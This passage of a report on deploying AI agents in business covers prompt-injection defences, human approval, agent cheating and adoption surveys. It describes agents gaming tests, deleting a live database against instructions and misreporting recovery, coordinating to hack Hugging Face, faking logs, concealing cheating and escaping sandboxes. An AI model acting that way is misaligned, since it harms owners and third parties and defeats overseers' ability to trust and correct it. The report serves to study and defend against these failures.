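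CaMeL is designed to guarantee that outside text can't add a tool call or change the order of the steps. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Outside text can still affect which of the planned branches runs, which they call branch steering. For example, an attacker might get the isolated model to report that a working kettle is broken, and the shop would then refund a customer who wasn't owed a refund. In this case, the attacker gains little more than they could by lying to a clerk.

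The rules also have to be right. If the shop decided that nothing in an email may influence a payment, the interpreter would block every refund, because the order number comes from the email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so skipping a branch can reveal a secret that no label records. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter. Whether the rules block an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so enough retries could leak a whole secret.

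### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the original code and rules.

| Model | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, CaMeL | Attacks that work, no defence | Attacks that work, CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
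| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL stops attacks that worked only 1.8% of the time, but it lowers task success by 30 points. That is a bad trade if a successful attack does about as much harm as a failed task. It could still be worthwhile if one successful attack would be a disaster, or if the attacker has far more resources than the one in this test.

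CaMeL lowers task completion for some kinds of work but not others. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent finished 70% of travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but CaMeL cut its completion of messaging tasks from 95% to 43%. Most of the travel requests specify everything the agent has to do, while every messaging task requires the agent to find some detail in outside text.

Most of the loss seems to come from the rules rather than from using two models. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it finished 67% to 71% of the tasks with the rule checks off and 37.5% with the checks on.

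Their own agent, Randori, recovers much of that loss. It first practises its program in a simulated world, and its planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. With GPT-5.2, Randori finished 75% of the 16 banking tasks, a sample small enough to leave a margin of error of 19 points. Attacks worked in two of 1,296 runs across three models. These were AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so a computer-checked proof that the labels track how data flows through the program is stronger evidence.

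Both successful attacks on Randori exploited the same user request, which told the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't stop this attack without also blocking the same task when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's creators had found the same weakness and excluded it from what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

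ROPE, from a team led by Ma, checks only the origin of sensitive values such as the payee. In the AutoDojo tests, GPT-4o-mini with ROPE finished 59.6% of tasks, and 4.4% of attacks worked. It looks like a good compromise, but another team should test it too.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because the planner has to prepare for pages it can't see. Foerster and colleagues got it to work by having the planner write long programs with many fallback branches. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could still steer it to a malicious site. Rules are little help here, because the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows at that point.

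Multi-agent systems have similar problems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's control flow guarantee to them, but branch steering remains possible. According to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), arranging the agents better can recover only part of the usefulness lost to data-flow rules.

### Do people check what they approve?

When an agent needs all three of Meta's properties, the usual fallback is to ask a person for approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but an experiment suggests that many are. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when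 the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own work. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software workers who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than increasingly trusting.

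Better requests from agents help, but they have a drawback. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge agents' requests, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own, such as a request to send an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from forbidden data.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
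| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Summary of the consequence, linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, but both worked much better than the short description. Even so, people who knew exactly what to look for approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. A clerk who sees one attack in thousands of refunds would probably do worse. Approving 1,000 refunds a day at 33 seconds each would also take more than nine hours.

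Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), such rules blocked 25 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than asking people each time, even though people asked each time approved 40% of those they saw.

Approval probably works best when it is rare and concerns something a person can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could let routine refunds to the original card go through and ask a clerk only about the few exceptions, such as a customer whose card has expired.

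### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C of the NCSC says injection can't be fully prevented in present models, so organisations should restrict what agents can do. Meta calls it a fundamental, unsolved weakness. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". But the company is optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly can greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default reflects similar confidence, though it says the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

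Hardly anyone claims to have solved hijacking completely, and the dispute is over whether a small remaining risk is tolerable. Banks tolerate card fraud because they can cap losses, spot patterns and reverse payments. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. A scam that fools one person often fails on the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a single text that hijacks one copy could hit thousands of companies in a day. But the developer can also fix every copy at once.

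The argument that the risk is manageable also depends on layers of defence failing independently. If they do, and an attack fools the model 0.5% of the time while a classifier misses 7% of attacks, only 0.035% should get past both. But text that fools one may also be more likely to fool the other. In Anthropic's adaptive coding test of Opus 5, for example, an added safeguard cut the success rate only to about a third. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters.

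For the shop, the limit on losses matters more than the exact success rate. Suppose it receives 100 malicious emails a day and 0.2% of them work. With a limit of $200 per attack, it loses $40 a day and saves $5,000 of labour on 1,000 refunds. If a new attack worked 20% of the time, the shop would lose $4,000 a day until someone noticed, which is still less than it saves. An agent that could pay invoices of $50,000 would lose $10,000 a day even at a 0.2% success rate.

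Browser agents have no such natural limit if they are logged in to a user's email and bank. People who want to restrict autonomy would keep agents logged out while browsing, which OpenAI also recommends where possible. Others consider the risk manageable and would let agents use the accounts but ask before important steps such as purchases. Attacks almost never succeeded in recent tests, which makes that reasonable for shopping or booking a table. The case for leaving an agent alone with a bank account is weaker, because people may approve its requests without reading them and data-flow rules work poorly for agents that act by clicking.

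The optimists' case is stronger for coding agents, since programmers can undo most changes to code. They can't take back a leaked password, so a cautious company would keep secrets and production systems out of the agent's reach and run the agent in a sandbox, although agents have sometimes left their sandboxes without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Auto mode takes much less work and is probably safe enough for code without access to secrets or live systems.

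The two positions lead to similar payment designs when the destination is already known. A refund to the original card needs no judgment about where the money should go, so a fixed rule can protect it with little downside. But a new supplier's account number has to come from outside, and a false invoice can look exactly like a real one. A cautious company would have an employee confirm every new or changed account by phoning a number already on file. A company that accepts more risk might let the agent make small first payments and delay large ones so there is time to cancel them.

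## Do agents stay within the limits they are given?

The refund agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. It might misread an instruction. If a supervisor tells it to refund everyone affected by the late deliveries, meaning those caused by last week's snowstorm, it might refund every late order of the past year. It might also take a shortcut that satisfies a test but leaves customers unpaid. If the shop judges it by how many complaints it closes within an hour, it could close the hard ones unread. Finally, it might knowingly break a rule, for example by splitting a $350 refund into two payments even though it recognises that the refund needs approval.

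The shop may not be able to tell from the payments alone whether the agent misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. Researchers look for the difference in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR concluded from such reasoning that models that cheated on its tests knew users didn't want them to.

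Clearer instructions should prevent many misreadings, but they only reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, with and without warnings against cheating. Some models searched the web for published solutions or read the answers from the testing software. The strictest warning listed forbidden behaviour and gave the penalty as automatic failure. Warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

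### Why training can reward cheating

When a program grades a model's work in reinforcement learning, training reinforces any behavior that passes its checks, whether or not it is honest. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without doing the task.

Suppose honest work passes a check 40% of the time and a cheat passes 90% of the time. A monitor catches a share *d* of the cheats and gives them zero. The average reward for cheating is then

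0.9 × (1 − *d*)

compared with 0.4 for honest work, so cheating pays until the monitor catches about 56% of cheats. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, and cheating pays unless the monitor catches every cheat. The monitor also teaches the wrong lesson if it catches only clumsy cheats, because the well-hidden ones still earn the full reward.

Developers can subtract points for cheating instead of giving zero. If a monitor catches half of the cheating attempts, a penalty of more than 0.9 points makes cheating score worse on average than honest work, even on impossible tasks. But a heavy penalty also punishes honest work that the monitor wrongly flags.

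Agents that cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

### The Replit deletion

In an early case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's commercial coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, although in fact he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

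The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Masad's remedy works whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

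OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, on a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into in the specified way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

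On 8 July, one of these agents found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, they had a way to generate the correct answer to any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

The agents could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read a description of ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. One agent, which had a larger budget than the one that started the board, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

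The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that someone had exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

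The agents apparently wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answers mattered less, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the other agents. They were therefore both taking a shortcut to satisfy a test and knowingly disregarding a rule. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, though one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings.

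About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking turned off for the test.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of runs, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also redact the report. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded those break-ins. The broad account is still well supported because it is based on the agents' own messages, but the details of their reasoning are less certain.

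OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. The company plans to isolate its research systems more tightly and to monitor agents' reasoning more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected credentials, improving its alerts and reporting the break-in to law enforcement.

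Agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other without a leader or a long campaign. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A company that uses many agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the agents' shared records instead of just marking them as wrong.

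### How often agents cheat

A buyer can't tell from the break-in how often a given agent will misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
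| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This resembles the case of the agent that destroyed the only copy of a long experiment in a run scored as solved.

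Small gaps between models could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. An average of 4% could come from an agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would be easier to work around than occasional cheating in every scenario.

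Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the items harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A score of 4% doesn't mean that an agent would cheat on 40 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds, because the tests are designed to find cheating and most refunds offer nothing to gain from a shortcut.

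Two tests disagree on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without commercial safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also turned off the model's hacking filters and used language models to simulate the results of every action.

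The tests used different scenarios, and OpenAI's may be closer to situations the company had trained Astra to handle. Transformer reports that Astra also often recognises when it is being tested, which might make it behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's 0% is encouraging, but AISI's result is a good reason not to treat the problem as fixed.

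### What an agent's own report is worth

AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

The agents' logs may also be unreliable. During the ExploitGym tests, agents developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer, not people. But the same method could also mislead an owner who reads the records.

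An agent could also do worse work than it can without saying so. Suppose the shop tells its agent to turn down certain claims, and the agent puts less effort into those. It handles 90% of ordinary claims correctly, but only 80% of the ones it should turn down. If the results were independent, the shop would have to check about 200 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the shop detected it, the cause might be that the claims the agent should turn down are harder to handle.

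An owner therefore can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. The shop should compare payments in the bank's records with orders in its database, using software the agent can't change. It can also occasionally slip in old cases with known answers. When the agent produces a report or research, there may be no independent record to compare it with, so checking takes far more skilled labour.

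### Can developers vouch for their models?

Customers also depend on developers' assurances, which rest partly on tests before release and on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Both became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that its tests were less useful because Astra was aware of being tested. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, is "deeply worried" by this trend. He considers such monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy and sees no good substitute yet.

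Outsiders can check only part of what a company tells them. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI may well be right that its commercial safeguards would have detected the break-in, and METR thought the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

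A model can endanger people outside the company that built it even if it is never sold. OpenAI never planned to sell the main model in the break-in, and has since deactivated and encrypted it.

### From the laboratory to the shop

Most of this evidence comes from conditions that a shop would never create. ExploitGym told agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks and ran them without the usual filters. The model most responsible for the break-in was never on sale. A refund agent that can only look up orders and repay the original card cannot attack another company, even if its model might do so in another setting.

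Some of the causes are common in business, though. Employers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, and they often judge work by a number that an agent could reach dishonestly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

Ordinary users' reports suggest a milder problem than laboratory tests do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and a complaint can be in more than one.

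| Complaint | Share of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |

About 79% of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a failure rate can't be calculated from them without the total number of runs. Users can't report cheating they didn't notice, so its true share may be higher. Still, agents that do more than their owners asked seem to be a much more common problem than agents that try to fool a test.

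Agents can cause harm in an office by exceeding their limits unnoticed. The AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore warn that agents with access to email and databases may expose sensitive information in response to a harmless request (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). For example, the refund agent might copy a customer's whole order history into a reply to the courier because it seemed helpful.

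For narrow jobs such as refunds, agents that exceed their authority on their own initiative are therefore probably less of a worry than agents that make ordinary mistakes, as long as the payment software enforces the limits. The laboratory evidence applies much more directly to coding agents with a command line, internet access and a company's passwords. If the owner of such an agent tells it to make a failing test pass by morning, and the test can't pass, the agent is in much the same position as those in ExploitGym. It should at least be able to report that the task is impossible, and its owner should accept that as a valid result.

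## What do organisations that use agents say holds them back?

Tests show how agents fail, but not whether those failures keep companies from using them. To find out, researchers have surveyed managers, interviewed the engineers who build agents and counted what agents do at work. The answers depend heavily on what counts as use. An employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email is using AI, but her employer may be far from letting an agent pay refunds unsupervised.

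### Many firms use AI, but few leave agents alone

In the US Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is higher among firms with at least 250 staff, for which Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% over the six latest surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

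Other surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that these numbers don't conflict. The Census Bureau samples all kinds of US businesses and asks about the past two weeks, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In September, 55.9% of US customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product. That figure excludes free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

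AI use can also be very light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Agents are less common than AI in general. McKinsey asked how far organisations had got with them, from experiments and pilots to "scaling".

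| McKinsey survey, May–June 2026 | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, smaller organisations | 22% |
| Scaling agents in IT, the most common function | 12% |
| Scaling agents in manufacturing, the least common | 3% |

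The figure for large organisations was 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations has not changed. But a company can scale agents and still require a clerk to approve their every action. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025 fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. That survey is old, and full trust is a high standard that many human employees wouldn't meet either.

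### How long agents work without a person

Usage records are less vague than surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

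Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a better model came out, as they might have if ability were the only limit. This is suggestive, but users may keep stretches short because they have learned where the agent goes wrong. Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, as the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

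People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

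The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls overstates the share of coding, because one coding agent can make hundreds of calls while the refund agent makes two. The 73% could be too low, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

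A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which are a substantial share of use and presumably the most autonomous. Claude Code now runs in auto mode by default, so users probably approve fewer actions than these figures imply.

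### Obstacles that agent builders rank

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in pilots. Most of these agents had little freedom. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent used in insurance, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

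Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. This conclusion relies on only 29 respondents, who ranked five broad categories of difficulty.

| Category | What it includes | Ranked first by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core technical performance | Reliability, growth in users, speed, computing resources | 11 people (38%) |
| Data and model integrity; system integration and validation | Data quality, changing models, older software, testing, security | 12 people between the two categories |
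| Compliance and user trust | Privacy, regulation, acceptance by users | 5 people (17%) |
| Transparency and governance | Explanations, bias, who is liable | 1 person (3%) |

With so few respondents, the true share for technical performance could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 56%. Data and integration together came first about as often as technical performance. The categories also mix different problems, so respondents worried about slow responses and those worried about wrong answers would both have picked technical performance. None of the five categories covers what an agent remembers between tasks.

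The interviews provide better evidence that reliability holds organisations back. Seven teams lacked good enough tests and relied on experts to review the agent's work while they built better ones. Five teams found that errors increased as tasks got more complex. Five, including some of the same teams, had to restrict their agents because older systems had their own security and compliance rules.

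These teams rank security below correctness, but it still limits how they use agents. Six of them let their agents read data but not change anything, and 52% of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees. Such caution keeps attacks rare, but it also rules out work that agents could do if security were better. The results also leave out projects that companies abandoned or never started. Most respondents were engineers, who may rank liability low because lawyers are responsible for it.

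The agents in the study ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now far behind the best models. Later surveys used different questions, so they can't directly show whether the ranking has changed.

### Did companies become more cautious in 2026?

One of those later surveys seems to show a sudden loss of trust. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks organisations whether they let agents change live software after automated tests but no human review. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that either allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

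The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. July's had 108 in total, Renascence reports. The respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. If they had been random samples, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. August's group contained more people with the final say on buying AI, 53% compared with 44%. This doesn't explain the fall, because the figure dropped even further among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The two groups could still differ in ways nobody measured.

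July's figure may also have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times reported that about two thirds of respondents in the previous survey allowed or planned unreviewed changes, though that share may be of a different group. A fall from two thirds to 56% would be much smaller. The break-in at Hugging Face that July could have made managers more careful, but the survey doesn't establish a cause.

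Counting respondents who allow unreviewed changes together with those who plan to also obscures how few already did. In August, 27% of all respondents let some low-risk agents make changes without review. Among organisations that test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of a customer within the past year. These failures are a good reason to keep a person in the process, and they suggest that the tests are unreliable as well as the agents.

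### Where the claim that 95% of pilots fail comes from

Chaney (2026) writes in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* that "nearly 95% of AI pilots fail to reach production." Versions of this claim have circulated since the summer of 2025, when Project NANDA at MIT published *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. That report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of public AI projects. Pan and colleagues describe it as a study of economic viability from business executives' viewpoint.

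In the report, 5% of organisations had got a custom or specialised AI tool into successful use. About 60% had evaluated such a tool and 20% had run a pilot, so the success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 25%. The 95% without a successful tool include the 80% that never ran a pilot. About 40% of organisations in the same report had deployed general-purpose chatbots.

Success also required a lasting effect on productivity or profit that people at the organisation had noticed. A tool that saved each clerk an hour a week might not have counted if the saving didn't show up in the accounts. The report called its findings preliminary, and its data came from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker.

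The research company Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI trials never reached widespread deployment (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*). But a company can run cheap trials to find out which ideas to drop, so a high failure rate doesn't show that the technology is useless or which of its weaknesses caused the failures.

### When checking decides whether an agent pays

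An agent can succeed in a pilot and still save no time. If a person reviews every result and catches every failure, the average saving per task is

saving = human time − review time − failure rate × repair time

The figures below are invented, but they show how the same formula can give very different results.

| | Software fix | Refund | Insurance authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
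| Review time | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Failure rate | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Repair time | 150 minutes | 15 minutes | 90 minutes |
| **Saving** | **67.5 minutes** | **6.5 minutes** | **10.5 minutes** |
| Saving with no failures | 105 minutes | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Saving with half the review time | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 33 minutes |

The insurance agent is the most accurate of the three but saves the smallest share of the work, because a nurse has to read nearly the whole file to check its work. Halving her review time would save another 22.5 minutes, while making the agent perfect would save only another 4.5 if she kept checking. For the software fix, fewer failures would help much more than faster review.

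A much more reliable agent could, however, let the insurer drop most of the review, which a slightly better one would not. If the nurse checked only one file in ten, the average review time would fall to 4.5 minutes per file, but with a 5% failure rate, 45 wrong decisions would go out for every 1,000 files. With a failure rate of 0.1%, about one would, which an insurer might accept.

Companies that use agents heavily are already short of people to check the agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the delays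 in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic is a very unusual employer because its staff build the product, but its experience suggests that review becomes a bigger bottleneck as agents get better, because they produce more for people to read.

As with approval requests, a company may pay staff to spend time reviewing an agent's work and get little independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent on a statistical analysis. Where the analysis involved a judgment call, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, better judgment on the agent's part can't explain how often they agreed with it.

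### The cost of running agents

The formula leaves out the cost of running the agent. At $60 an hour, the savings in the table are worth $67.50 for the software fix, $6.50 for the refund and $10.50 for the insurance file. A run that cost $8 would cost more than the refund saves but would hardly matter for the software fix.

About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The most successful users reported this constraint with coding agents about three times as often as others did. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Most teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible compared with the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. In *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey by the software vendor Cleanlab, cost was the top concern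 for smaller deployments. Cost therefore seems to limit how much some organisations use agents more often than whether they use them, except where the work is already cheap.

### Messy data, unwritten rules and staff skills

A company's own systems and unwritten rules can hold back even an agent that makes no mistakes. If the shop keeps orders in one database and delivery dates in spreadsheets from three couriers, the agent can't check the 30-day refund limit until someone connects them. If staff always waive the limit in January for Christmas presents but nobody has written this down, the agent will refuse refunds that any clerk would have given.

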